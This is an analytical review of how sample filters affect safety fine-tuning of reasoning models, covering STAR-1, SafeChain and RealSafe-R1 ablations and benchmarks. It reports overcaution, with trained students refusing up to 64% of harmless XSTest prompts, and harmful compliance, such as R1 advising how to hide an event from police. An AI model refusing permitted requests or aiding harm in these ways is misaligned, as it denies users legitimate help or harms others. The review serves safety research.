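# Which filters improve safety fine-tuning of reasoning models: the evidence from ablations

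## What the datasets contain and what a filter can remove

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 made this type of model widely known in 2024, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download. Reasoning models differ from earlier chat models in their training, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports no obvious difference in structure.

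DeepSeek also published six smaller reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it made from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models by distillation. In distillation, a teacher model, here R1, writes training samples, and a student model learns to reproduce them through further training, called supervised fine-tuning.

The distilled models did well on mathematics but answered many harmful prompts. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested five of them on four sets of harmful requests. The smallest responded safely 35.8% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 68.4%. Ordinary Qwen chat models of the same sizes reached 81.6% and 88.0%.

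Several research groups have since published datasets to repair this, including STAR-1, SafeChain and RealSafe-R1. Each sample in these datasets consists of a prompt, a reasoning trace and a final answer. The builders usually generate many more samples than they publish. A filter is any rule for deciding which samples to keep, and its yield is the share of generated samples it keeps. Yields can be very low, and the builders still pay to generate the samples they discard, so it matters which filters change the behaviour of the model trained on the rest.

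### Why the distilled models complied

The 70-billion-parameter model shows most clearly how distillation can affect safety, because DeepSeek built it from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model that had already been safety-trained. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two models. After distillation, the share of safe responses fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies, and from 70.4% to 43.2% on a test of malicious code execution. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning on reasoning data eroded the earlier safety training.

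Erosion of safety training cannot fully explain the smaller models' unsafe behaviour. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the model DeepSeek started from in each case, and none of those below 70 billion parameters is an instruct version, so there was probably little safety training to lose. More likely, the distillation samples contained few refusals and trained these models to work through whatever a prompt asks.

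R1 itself was a poor example to follow. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its response to a user who wants to hold a large event without the police finding out. R1 raises the question of legality in its trace, but its answer recommends encrypted messaging and invitation-only platforms. Zhou and colleagues observed that R1 models usually refuse if they conclude in the trace that a request is unsafe, and otherwise comply. When Jiang and colleagues forced the distilled 7-billion-parameter model to start its answer after an empty trace, its share of safe responses on one benchmark rose from 36.4% to 99.7%, so the model could refuse, but its own reasoning led it away from refusing.

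Work from 2026 finds the same problem in newer settings. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that simple distillation for reasoning systematically degrades safety, whether or not the resulting model thinks at length before answering. This can happen without harmful training text. The corpus in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), which studies how reasoning fine-tuning weakens existing guardrails, has no harmful content, and a keyword search of its 10,000 examples found little beyond the word "ricin" in chemistry problems. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched the thinking mode of Qwen3 models on and off without changing the weights. With thinking on, unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion.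 The difference was significant in paired tests only at the three smaller sizes.

### What the fine-tuning is meant to do

If a model's reasoning trace determines its answer, a natural way to make the answer safer is to train the model on better traces. Dataset builders give a teacher model a harmful prompt, often with a safety policy or an instruction to look for risks. The teacher writes a trace that identifies the harm and an answer that declines the request, and the student model is trained to reproduce both. This approach follows OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason over written safety rules before they respond.

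For STAR-1, Wang and colleagues trained the student on 1,000 samples for five passes in batches of 128, for a total of 40 update steps. They computed the loss only on the trace and the answer, so the student does not learn to write the harmful prompt. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards.

Including reasoning traces in the training samples makes safety training more effective. When the STAR-1 team removed the traces and trained on answers alone, the 7-billion-parameter student averaged 79.2% safe responses, against 93.3% with traces and 45.4% before any safety training. Training on answers alone can also damage other skills. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 40,000 GPT-3.5 answers without traces, and its score on a programming benchmark dropped from 39.3% to 14.5%. *ThinkSafe* (2026) calls such losses the "safety tax", an established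 term for a model regaining safety at the cost of reasoning.

### Three things a filter can inspect

Some filters look only at the prompt. Deduplication removes prompts that nearly repeat one another. A category check assigns each prompt to a type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, and drops prompts that fit none. A difficulty check keeps a prompt only if the student gets it wrong. All of these can run before the teacher writes any responses, so rejected prompts use little compute.

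Filters on the trace and answer come later and take more compute, because the teacher model has already generated the text. A judge score is a grade that a language model gives the sample against written criteria. A guard model is a classifier trained to label text safe or unsafe. Llama-Guard is a common one, and ReasoningShield is a newer one made for the output of reasoning models, including the trace. A refusal check tests only whether the answer explicitly declines a harmful request. For harmless prompts, the builder can reverse the check and drop the answers that refuse.

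The remaining filters change the mix of the whole dataset. Balancing removes samples from categories or sources that are too common. The builder also decides how many benign samples to include, meaning harmless prompts with helpful answers. Filters that remove individual samples also change this mix, so the groups of filters interfere with one another. Jiang and colleagues drew equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts for SafeChain, but 55% of the 40,000 samples left after a safety screen and a rule about traces were benign.

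An invented sample shows how much the verdicts can differ. The prompt is "For my novel, explain how a burglar would get through my neighbour's back door." The trace is "The novel may be a cover, and breaking into a house is a crime. The writing part is fine, though, so I could help with the scene and leave out any method." The answer is "Burglars in fiction work best when the reader feels their nerves. Try opening with the sound of a dog."

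Llama-Guard would probably pass this sample, because nothing in it helps a burglar. A refusal check would drop it because the answer contains no refusal, and so would a judge using STAR-1's criteria, which require the trace to apply specific policy rules. Deduplication would remove it only if the pool already held a near copy. Balancing would remove it only if the pool had too many prompts about crime, and a difficulty check would do so only if the student already handled the prompt safely. No one can tell by reading the sample whether training on it does harm.

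### Three outcomes and their benchmarks

A filter can change the trained model in three ways that matter here. Harmlessness is how reliably the model withholds help from harmful requests. Researchers report it as a safety rate, the share of responses to harmful prompts that a grader labels safe, or as an attack success rate, the share labelled unsafe. The usual tests are these:

- StrongREJECT: 313 malicious prompts on themes such as violence, deception and hate.
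- JBB-Behaviors: 100 distinct kinds of misuse, compiled with OpenAI's usage policies in view.
- WildChat: harmful requests from real conversations with ChatGPT.
- WildJailbreak: jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request; studies often sample 250.
- AdvBench: harmful questions, often cut to 50 and put to the model both plainly and after an attack program has reworded them.

Papers that test on the same benchmark may use different sets of prompts. STAR-1 used 370 prompts from WildChat, while RealSafe-R1 used 254. Automatic graders also make mistakes. Jiang and colleagues compared four of them with human labels on 272 responses, and the best, Llama-Guard, agreed with the humans 88.2% of the time.

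Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. The standard test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "execute" a plan, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A grader labels each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Scoring varies; STAR-1, for example, counts a partial refusal as half a success.

Retained reasoning ability is whatever skill at mathematics, science and programming survives the safety training. Five benchmarks recur:

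- MATH-500: 500 school and competition problems.
- AIME 2024: 30 hard problems from an American mathematics competition.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 science questions at doctoral level.
- LiveCodeBench: competitive programming tasks, 166 in the version that safety studies tend to use.
- HumanEval: 164 short tasks in Python.

### What a clean test of a filter needs

An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one component and holds the rest fixed. To test a filter this way, researchers train one student on the filtered samples and an identical student on a control set. Both sets should draw on the same pool of prompts, because prompts differ in subject and difficulty. They should also use the same teacher with the same instruction, or the traces will differ even before filtering. The number of samples and training steps should match too, since more samples or longer training can themselves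 change a model's safety.

The control should be a random subset of the unfiltered pool, because the real alternative to filtering is to take samples as they come. Comparing the samples with the best scores against those with the worst exaggerates the filter's benefit. Where the filter keeps few samples, a further control on the whole pool is useful, because it tests whether the builder would have done better to keep every sample already generated. Few studies meet all these conditions. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) met most of them when it tested the removal of samples with risky patterns in the trace. The sets came from one pool, R1 had written all the responses under its default prompt, and each set held 250 samples. However, ReasoningShield had already screened the baseline set, so the experiment measures what the further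 removal adds to the guard model, but not what the guard model itself contributes.

Comparing models trained on two finished datasets reveals almost nothing about the datasets' filters, because too much else differs. The RealSafe-R1 team compared its 8-billion-parameter model with the one released by the SafeChain team. They report StrongREJECT harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.19 for SafeChain's model and 0.00 for their own. The RealSafe-R1 team had discarded answers without an explicit refusal, while the SafeChain team had filtered with a guard model, but the gap doesn't show that the refusal check is the better filter. The prompts came from different collections. RealSafe-R1's traces came from R1, which was instructed to refuse, and SafeChain's came from R1's 70-billion-parameter distillation, which was not. More than half of SafeChain is benign, while RealSafe-R1 contains only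 harmful prompts. On the published settings, a SafeChain run takes about 10,000 update steps and a RealSafe-R1 run fewer than 120. Any of these differences could produce the gap, though the comparison is still a fair guide to which model to download. Latif and colleagues make the same complaint about released reasoning models in general, which differ in data, scale and training objective.

The recipes themselves differ as follows.

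| Dataset | Teacher | Filter | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | DeepSeek-R1, with a written safety policy for each category | Deduplication of prompts; top marks from GPT-4o on all three criteria; balancing of categories and sources | 1,000 |
| SafeChain | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-Guard must label all five responses to a prompt safe; one of the five stays | 40,000 |
| RealSafe-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, with an instruction to refuse clear risks | Removal of answers without an explicit refusal | 15,000 |

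## The case for keeping only top-scored traces

STAR-1 has the strictest filter of the three datasets. Wang and colleagues had R1 write a trace and an answer for each of 40,961 harmful prompts, then discarded almost 98% of the results. They expected a small set of excellent samples to teach a model more than a large set of mixed quality.

The idea of keeping only top-scored traces comes from work on other skills. In 2023, the LIMA project fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hand-picked examples, and it performed comparably to models trained on far more data. LIMO did something similar for mathematics with 817 examples, and the s1 project cut a pool of 59,000 reasoning samples to 1,000. Wang and colleagues judged that SafeChain's 40,000 samples had done little for safety, which gave them a reason to doubt the alternative of using a large dataset.

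The argument for keeping only top-scored traces combines two separate claims, that 1,000 samples are enough and that they should be the highest-scoring ones. There is good reason to think 1,000 might be enough whatever their scores. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) found that seven reasoning models detected harmful prompts almost perfectly yet complied with harmful requests at high rates. If a model can already recognize harmful requests, training only has to make it act on that recognition, and a modest number of examples could do this. Testing whether the examples also need perfect scores would take an ablation.

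### How GPT-4o scores a sample

GPT-4o received each sample together with the safety policy for the prompt's category, and graded it from 0 to 10 on three criteria:

- Safety compliance: the trace and the answer must be helpful, honest and harmless. Slightly risky wording costs a point or two.
- Policy relevancy: the trace must apply only the rules that fit the request and must use their specific content. A trace with one or two unnecessary rules gets an 8, and a trace that lists policy names without explaining them gets a 2 or 3.
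- Reasoning accuracy: the trace must be logical and must agree with the answer. Small gaps bring the grade down to 8 or 9.

The filter kept only samples whose three scores were all 10, which left 2,368 (5.8%). A balancing step then reduced these to 1,000.

Policy relevancy and reasoning accuracy depend more on how the trace is written than on whether the response is safe. In the March 2026 AAAI proceedings version of their paper, Wang and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details. The trace cites the privacy rule that requires a refusal, and the answer refuses. Llama-Guard would almost certainly pass this sample, but STAR-1's rule discards it because its grades are 9, 7 and 8. If the example is typical, many of the 38,593 samples that fell short were safe refusals with poorly written traces, and the value of the filter depends on whether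 better-written traces make the student model safer.

The difference between a 9 and a 10 is small. On policy relevancy, a trace gets a 9 if it picks the right rules and mostly includes their content, and a 10 if it uses their specific content. Wang and colleagues don't report comparing GPT-4o's grades with human grades or grading the traces a second time, so it is unclear how many of the 2,368 traces would get three 10s again.

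### What the finished dataset achieved

Training on STAR-1 made all five distilled models safer, raising their average safety rate over four benchmarks by 40.0 points. The gain shrank with size, from 54.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 27.7 at 32 billion, mainly because the larger models were safer before training. Every distilled model ended 8 to 13 points above the ordinary chat model of the same size. The 32-billion-parameter model responded safely to all of StrongREJECT and 99% of JBB-Behaviors. Its rates were lower on WildChat (91.6%) and WildJailbreak (93.6%).

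Reasoning ability changed little. Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines). The largest student gained 1.3 points and the other four lost between 1.1 and 3.0, with the 7-billion-parameter student losing the most. The average loss was 1.1 points.

All of these figures compare a student with the same model before safety training. They show that the whole recipe works, but they don't isolate the effect of the score filter.

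### Top scores against medium scores

To test the filter itself, the team built a second set of 1,000 samples from the same 41,000, with an average score of 7.7. Both sets have the same teacher, instructions and number of samples. The team trained the students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (1.5B and 7B in the table) on each set, on 1,000 random samples from SafeChain, and on all 40,000 SafeChain samples. The table lists safety rates and average reasoning accuracy in percent.

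| Student | Training set | StrongREJECT | JBB-Behaviors | WildChat | WildJailbreak | Average safety | Average reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 18.2 | 19.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 35.8 | 44.2 |
| 1.5B | SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1 | 43.0 | 80.3 | 74.8 | 66.1 | 41.3 |
| 1.5B | SafeChain, all 40,000 | 64.9 | 63.0 | 85.4 | 72.0 | 71.3 | 40.0 |
| 1.5B | STAR-1, medium scores | 72.8 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 70.4 | 76.0 | 41.6 |
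| 1.5B | STAR-1, top scores | 93.3 | 96.0 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 90.3 | 43.0 |
| 7B | None | 36.1 | 37.0 | 58.4 | 50.0 | 45.4 | 60.4 |
| 7B | SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.8 | 58.0 | 80.0 | 63.6 | 67.1 | 60.6 |
| 7B | SafeChain, all 40,000 | 64.9 | 64.0 | 84.3 | 69.2 | 70.6 | 59.7 |
| 7B | STAR-1, medium scores | 93.3 | 92.0 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 83.9 | 57.7 |
| 7B | STAR-1, top scores | 99.0 | 98.0 | 88.4 | 87.6 | 93.3 | 57.4 |

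The top-scored set beat the medium set on every safety benchmark with both students, by an average of 14.3 points at 1.5B and 9.4 at 7B. At 1.5B the widest gap was on StrongREJECT, where the requests are blunt. The 7B student refused most blunt requests after training on either set, and the score mattered mainly on WildChat and WildJailbreak. Training on the top-scored set led to about 45 fewer unsafe responses to WildChat's 370 prompts and 34 fewer to WildJailbreak's 250. Gaps this wide are unlikely to come from the choice of test prompts, but the team reports only one result per training set, so the variation between repeated training runs is unknown.

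The filter had no consistent effect on reasoning. The 1.5B student scored 1.4 points higher after training on the top-scored set, almost entirely because it answered 12 more of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly. The 7B student scored 0.3 points lower, with small gains in mathematics and losses of 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 4.3 on HumanEval.

Removing the traces did more damage than lowering the scores at both 1.5B (36.2 points) and 7B. Having some trace to imitate seems to matter more than having the best one. The score also had a smaller effect on the larger student, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Wang and colleagues did not run the comparison at 8B, 14B or 32B, where safety training had less left to add, so the filter may matter less there.

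### Splitting the lead over SafeChain

Wang and colleagues also use these results to explain why STAR-1 beats SafeChain. Over the two students, the top-scored set averaged 25.2 points more than the random 1,000 from SafeChain. The medium set was already 13.4 points ahead of SafeChain, and they credit this part to reasoning over written policies. They credit the remaining 11.9 points to the score. (The parts add up to 25.3 because of rounding.)

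The same calculation for each benchmark, from the figures above, gives a less tidy picture:

| Benchmark | Lead of the medium set over SafeChain 1,000 | Further lead of the top-scored set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 16.6 | 13.1 | 29.7 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 36.0 | 10.5 | 46.5 |
| WildChat | −2.2 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| WildJailbreak | 3.0 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
| Average | 13.4 | 11.9 | 25.2 |

The gain from the score is spread fairly evenly across benchmarks, but two thirds of the 13.4 points come from JBB-Behaviors alone, and on WildChat the medium set did slightly worse than SafeChain. If policy-based reasoning were the whole cause of the 13.4 points, it would have to help a great deal with the blunt requests in JBB-Behaviors and not at all with the requests in WildChat, which real users sent to ChatGPT.

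Other differences between the datasets, such as their teachers and prompts, could produce this pattern. STAR-1 draws on 18 collections, several of which consist of direct harmful instructions much like those in StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors. The team removed training prompts that closely resembled test prompts, so the student cannot have memorized the test, but it may still have had more practice with that style of request.

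The share of benign samples may matter most. STAR-1's prompts are all harmful, whereas a random 1,000 samples from SafeChain would include about 550 benign ones. In and colleagues varied this share in their own 1,000-sample dataset. Their 7B student complied with 14.3% of harmful prompts when trained with 100 benign samples and 73.4% when trained with 500, not far below its 82.2% before safety training. An 8B student went from 4.8% to 73.8%. The effect is probably weaker in SafeChain, because In and colleagues kept their harmful samples very short and gave their benign samples full-length traces, so the benign text dominated the training. But a fraction of that effect would be enough to explain the 13.4 points.

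Measuring what policy-based reasoning contributes would require giving the same teacher the same prompts with and without the policies. The comparison with SafeChain cannot separate these causes, so the 13.4 points are best read as the combined effect of everything except the score.

SafeChain's results are better evidence that quantity matters little. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 40,000 samples raised average safety by 5.2 points for the 1.5B student and 3.5 points for the 7B student, but lowered reasoning accuracy by about one point. On StrongREJECT, safety fell slightly for both students. When In and colleagues repeated the comparison on five students with different judges, the larger set reduced harmful compliance by only 2.6 points on average.

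The top-scored 1,000 samples also beat the full SafeChain set by 20.9 points on safety. Wang and colleagues report that average reasoning was about the same, at 50.2% against 49.9%, but this average combines a 3.0-point advantage for STAR-1 at 1.5B with a 2.3-point disadvantage at 7B. More importantly, the two sets differ in recipe as well as size (1,000 samples against 40,000), and the team never trained a student on the unfiltered 41,000 samples of its own pool.

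### What the ablation leaves open

The team picked the medium set for its middling scores, so it is not a random control. Whether the real benefit of filtering is larger or smaller than 11.9 points depends on the average score of the whole pool, which the paper does not give. If a typical sample scores about 9, a random 1,000 would probably train a safer student than the medium set did, and the benefit is smaller. If a typical sample scores below 7.7, the benefit is larger. The appendix reports the medium set's average score and score distribution, but not how the team chose the individual samples or whether they balanced them by category, as they did the top-scored ones.

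The ablation also never separates the three criteria. An average of 7.7 can come from a 10 for safety, a 5 for policy relevancy and an 8 for reasoning, or from a 7 for safety and two 8s. Under the rubric, a sample with a 7 for safety contains minor harmful elements, while a sample with a 10 for safety and a 5 for relevancy is harmless but cites wrong rules or misses important ones. The published averages don't show which kind of sample is more common in the medium set. If many of its samples have low safety grades, the ablation mainly shows that training on slightly harmful text is bad, and a guard model could have removed that text with less compute. If the low grades are mostly for relevancy, then careful citation of policy does make students safer, and only a judge that is given the policy can select for it.

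The team also did not try a looser rule, such as a 9 or better on every criterion. Comparing a set of perfect scores with a set that averages 7.7 cannot show whether safety rises steadily with the score or levels off before 10. This matters because R1 had to write about 17 responses for every one that got full marks, and a developer who could accept 9s might need far fewer.

The comparison also leaves out over-refusal. A student that refuses nearly everything gets an excellent safety rate, so part of the 11.9 points could come from general caution. Wang and colleagues measured over-refusal only for the finished dataset, where they found signs of it. In and colleagues trained the same two students on STAR-1 and found that the 1.5B student refused 64.0% of XSTest's safe prompts and the 7B student 30.0%, compared with less than 3% after training on SafeChain. Nobody has published the matching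 figures for the medium set. If students trained on that set refuse fewer safe prompts, the filter's advantage would look smaller.

The AAAI version repeats the ablation with the same numbers, and its main text adds no random control. Wang and colleagues list the full 41,000 samples for download on their project page, so anyone can draw 1,000 at random and train a student on them in under an hour with the team's settings and hardware.

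### Tests by other groups

The most thorough test of STAR-1 is by In and colleagues. They trained all five distilled models on it, tested them on six sets of harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and had several language models vote on whether each response complied. These votes matched human labels well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.90. The models trained on STAR-1 complied with 18% to 23% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 57% to 77% for those trained on the 1,000-sample SafeChain set. STAR-1 therefore also outperforms SafeChain with other judges and other attacks.

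The absolute safety of models trained on STAR-1 is less certain. On WildJailbreak, the STAR-1 students in this rerun complied with 42% to 52% of the prompts, while Llama-Guard had labelled 85% to 94% of responses safe in the original evaluation. The two measures differ because a model can go along with a disguised request but write something harmless, which counts as compliance but not as an unsafe response. Still, the top-scored set had its widest average lead over the medium set on WildJailbreak, and that lead rests on Llama-Guard's labels alone. The central ablation remains unreplicated because In and colleagues did not train on the medium set.

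Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* that training on curated safe answers teaches imitation without understanding. They asked models to judge whether given answers to jailbreak prompts were safe, before and after safety training. Training made the models' own responses safer, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model became steadily worse at judging answers, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed near chance. They therefore train students to criticize their own answers, including unsafe ones, which STAR-1's scorer would reject. Their experiment did not vary the quality of the training samples, so it does not contradict the ablation, but it suggests that a student can copy a well-argued refusal without learning what makes an answer unsafe.

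The strongest evidence against keeping only top-scored traces comes from In and colleagues' own dataset. They drew about 900 harmful and 100 benign prompts from SafeChain at random, without scoring anything, and gave every trace the same structure. For a harmful prompt, the trace has one sentence restating the request, one labeling it harmful with a reason, and a fixed line ending the deliberation. Students trained on these 1,000 samples complied with 4% to 14% of harmful prompts, less than the STAR-1 students at every model size. Reasoning accuracy was similar, and over-refusal was somewhat higher at four of the five sizes.

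So a small dataset can make a student model safe without a score filter. Scoring might still help when R1 writes freely, because those traces vary a lot, while traces with a fixed structure differ little. The two approaches may work for the same reason, since STAR-1's scorer gives higher scores to traces that name the relevant rule and then follow it, and In and colleagues write that pattern into every sample.

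They also found that a larger set could be better. Increasing it from 1,000 to 3,000 samples cut the 7B student's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts from 31.6% to 2.4%, and its harmful compliance from 14.3% to 10.4%. The 8B student's over-refusal fell from 14.0% to 2.4%, with harmful compliance almost unchanged. The case for a very small dataset looks weaker when over-refusal is taken into account.

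## The case for a pass-or-fail safety check

SafeChain used a much less demanding filter than STAR-1. Jiang and colleagues had Llama-Guard check only whether each response was safe, without considering whether it cited the right policy. Their method assumes that this check is enough to screen long reasoning traces. They also argue that a student model keeps its skill at mathematics and programming when the training text resembles the reasoning it already writes. Their teacher was a larger model from the same family as the students, and it answered in its usual style.

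### From 50,000 prompts to 40,000 samples

The team drew 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, 12,500 from each of its four categories. Plain harmful prompts are direct requests for something dangerous, and disguised harmful prompts are jailbreaks. Plain benign prompts are harmless requests that use alarming words or involve sensitive topics, and disguised benign prompts look like jailbreaks but are written without harmful intent.

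DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model then generated five responses to every prompt, 250,000 in all. The team kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard labelled all five responses safe, and drew one of the five at random as the training sample. The final 40,000 samples represent 80% of the prompts but only 16% of the responses. The share of responses could not have exceeded 20%, because the team kept at most one per prompt.

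This waste cost little money. The responses totaled about 258 million tokens (word fragments), and the team estimates that they cost about $200, or half a cent per finished sample. One response per prompt would have cost about $40. If the rule has a serious drawback, it is the loss of the prompts it removes.

SafeChain's total is a round number, and its benign 55% divides into exactly 11,056 plain and 11,056 disguised prompts, so the team probably kept every harmful prompt that passed the filter and filled the remaining places evenly with benign ones. If so, the removal rate for harmful prompts is a better measure of how strict the filter was. It removed 31% of the plain harmful prompts and 26% of the disguised ones. Disguised requests may have passed more often because the teacher sometimes answered them with vague or fictional text that contained nothing dangerous.

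### How often Llama-Guard is wrong

Llama-Guard agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses that six reasoning models gave to StrongREJECT prompts. A search for refusal phrases agreed with the human labels on only 70.2%.

The paper does not list Llama-Guard's two kinds of error separately, but its published figures are enough to calculate them. An evaluator that called every response unsafe would have been right 47.1% of the time, so 128 of the 272 responses were unsafe. Llama-Guard's accuracy and F1 score are then possible only if it passed 29 of the 128 unsafe responses and flagged 3 of the 144 safe ones. It therefore rarely rejects a safe response but passes about 23% of unsafe ones, at least for blunt requests like those in StrongREJECT.

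Checking the trace as well as the answer catches many more bad samples. Llama-Guard labeled the two parts separately for responses from the whole R1 family. Among responses with safe answers, 35% had an unsafe trace on StrongREJECT and 14% did on WildJailbreak. A filter that checked only answers would have passed all of these, and the student would have learned to write harmful text before refusing. However, Llama-Guard detects only harmful content, so a trace that wavers for a long time before refusing can still pass.

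### What the five-of-five rule selects

Let p be the probability that Llama-Guard labels a response to a given prompt as safe. If the five responses are independent, all five pass and the prompt is kept with probability p⁵. A looser rule, which keeps the prompt if at least one response passes and trains on a passing response, would keep it with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

| Chance that one response passes (p) | Prompt survives if all five must pass | Prompt survives if one must pass |
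|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | over 99% |
| 0.8 | 33% | over 99% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 83% |

Both rules use the same generated text and the same guard, and for each prompt they keep, the training sample is a random response that passed the check. They differ only in which prompts reach the student, so the five-of-five rule is mostly a filter on prompts. It removes most of the prompts on which the teacher often fails the check. In a pool split evenly between prompts with a 0.95 pass rate and prompts with a 0.6 pass rate, the harder prompts would fall from half of the pool to 9% of those kept.

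The formula applies to each prompt separately, so using a pool's average safety rate gives the wrong yield. The 70-billion-parameter teacher responded safely to a sample of StrongREJECT prompts 60.0% of the time. If every prompt had p = 0.6, all five responses would be safe for 8% of prompts, but the observed figure was 33.3%. On WildJailbreak, the average was 71.6%, which would give 19%, but the observed figure was 52.0%. The yields are higher because the teacher responds safely to some prompts nearly every time and to others almost never. This is why SafeChain could keep more than two thirds of its harmful prompts under such a strict rule, and why the prompts it kept are mostly ones the teacher could already handle reliably.

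The strict rule, which requires all five responses to pass, helps compensate for the guard's errors. Suppose the teacher always answers a certain prompt unsafely and Llama-Guard misses 23% of unsafe responses. One bad response would pass a single check 23% of the time, but five would all pass less than 0.1% of the time. Under the looser rule, which requires only one of the five to pass, the prompt would get through more than 70% of the time. These figures assume independent errors, and a guard that misreads one response to a prompt will probably misread others like it, so the real protection is weaker. Checking each sample with a second guard model could provide some of the same benefit while losing fewer hard prompts.

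### The comparison with GPT-3.5

Jiang and colleagues compared SafeChain with a second dataset, which paired the same 40,000 prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model. They trained the 7- and 8-billion-parameter distilled models on each dataset. The table gives percentages, and higher is better in every column except XSTest, which measures refusals of harmless prompts.

| Student | Training responses | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
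|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 36.4 | 49.6 | 3.2 | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 39.3 |
| 7B | GPT-3.5 | 95.2 | 96.8 | 8.4 | 79.4 | 33.3 | 62.2 | 14.5 |
| 7B | SafeChain | 53.4 | 61.2 | 4.4 | 83.6 | 33.3 | 63.4 | 39.6 |
| 8B | None | 46.6 | 48.8 | 2.0 | 86.6 | 16.7 | 45.1 | 40.4 |
| 8B | GPT-3.5 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 5.2 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 51.2 | 17.4 |
| 8B | SafeChain | 62.3 | 62.8 | 2.4 | 83.2 | 43.3 | 54.9 | 40.5 |

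Training on GPT-3.5's answers made both students far safer, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's strong moderation of that model. It also more than doubled over-refusal and cut LiveCodeBench scores by more than half. Training on SafeChain kept the programming scores intact, but the 7B student still gave unsafe responses to almost half of StrongREJECT prompts. Wang and colleagues measured a higher safety rate of 64.9% in their rerun, but that is still low for a student trained on 40,000 samples that a guard model had approved.

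The experiment doesn't show whether the filter helped, because both sets use the same prompts, which had already passed the five-of-five rule. Only the responses differ. The GPT-3.5 responses come from a different teacher with different safety training, have no reasoning traces, and average 250 tokens, against 1,049 for SafeChain's. The experiment therefore can't show whether the source or the form of the responses preserved the LiveCodeBench score.

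The damage from GPT-3.5's answers was also uneven. On HumanEval's short tasks, the 7B student improved by 23 points after training on those answers and by 24 after SafeChain. The clearest losses were on LiveCodeBench for both students and on MATH-500 for the 8B student. A long trace probably helps most on these tasks, so the pattern fits the idea that training on short answers discourages students from reasoning at length. The 8B student's jump on AIME 2024 after SafeChain deserves less weight, because it amounts to 8 more correct answers out of 30 and safety data has no obvious reason to improve competition mathematics.

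### Does the training text need to resemble the student's own?

*ThinkSafe* gives the resemblance idea a mathematical form. Its measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one departs from the other. Let α be the probability that the student's own response to a prompt passes the guard, and let r be any source of responses that all pass. Then:

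KL(r ‖ student) = −ln α + KL(r ‖ student's passing responses)

The last term is zero only when r is the student itself with its rejected responses removed. The student's own accepted responses are therefore the safe training text that requires the least change to the student. The remaining distance, −ln α, is 0.05 for a prompt that the student handles safely 95% of the time and 0.51 for one it handles safely 60% of the time. Text from any other teacher adds to this distance, even if the teacher is the same size as the student. The proof concerns probability distributions, and *ThinkSafe* acknowledges that a smaller distance does not guarantee better benchmark scores.

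The experiments offer partial support. Two similarly sized models from different families, Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, each wrote safety data for the other. The R1 student became safer, as the average of its harmful-response and over-refusal rates fell 14.3 points. But reasoning scores fell for both students, by 22.6 points for Qwen3. That would leave the Qwen3 student about 11 points below where the R1 model that wrote its data scored before safety training, so imitating a weaker reasoner cannot explain the whole loss.

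Another *ThinkSafe* experiment kept the same source of text but removed the reasoning traces from refusals, leaving them in the benign samples. The 8-billion-parameter R1 student's average reasoning score fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. The traces help preserve ability, but this loss was much smaller than the one GPT-3.5's answers caused on LiveCodeBench.

*ThinkSafe* also measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For Qwen3-1.7B, the student's own data scored 1.55, while STAR-1's data scored 7.35. This is weaker evidence, because formulaic text gets a low perplexity whoever writes it.

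*ThinkSafe* retrained seven students on SafeChain's data, with mixed effects on their reasoning. The teacher was an R1 model, so if resemblance to the teacher were what mattered, the three R1 students should have lost less than the four Qwen3 students. The 1.5B and 7B R1 students held steady, but the 8B student lost 3.6 points. Among the Qwen3 students, the two smallest lost 5.1 and 3.9 points, while the largest gained 2.6.

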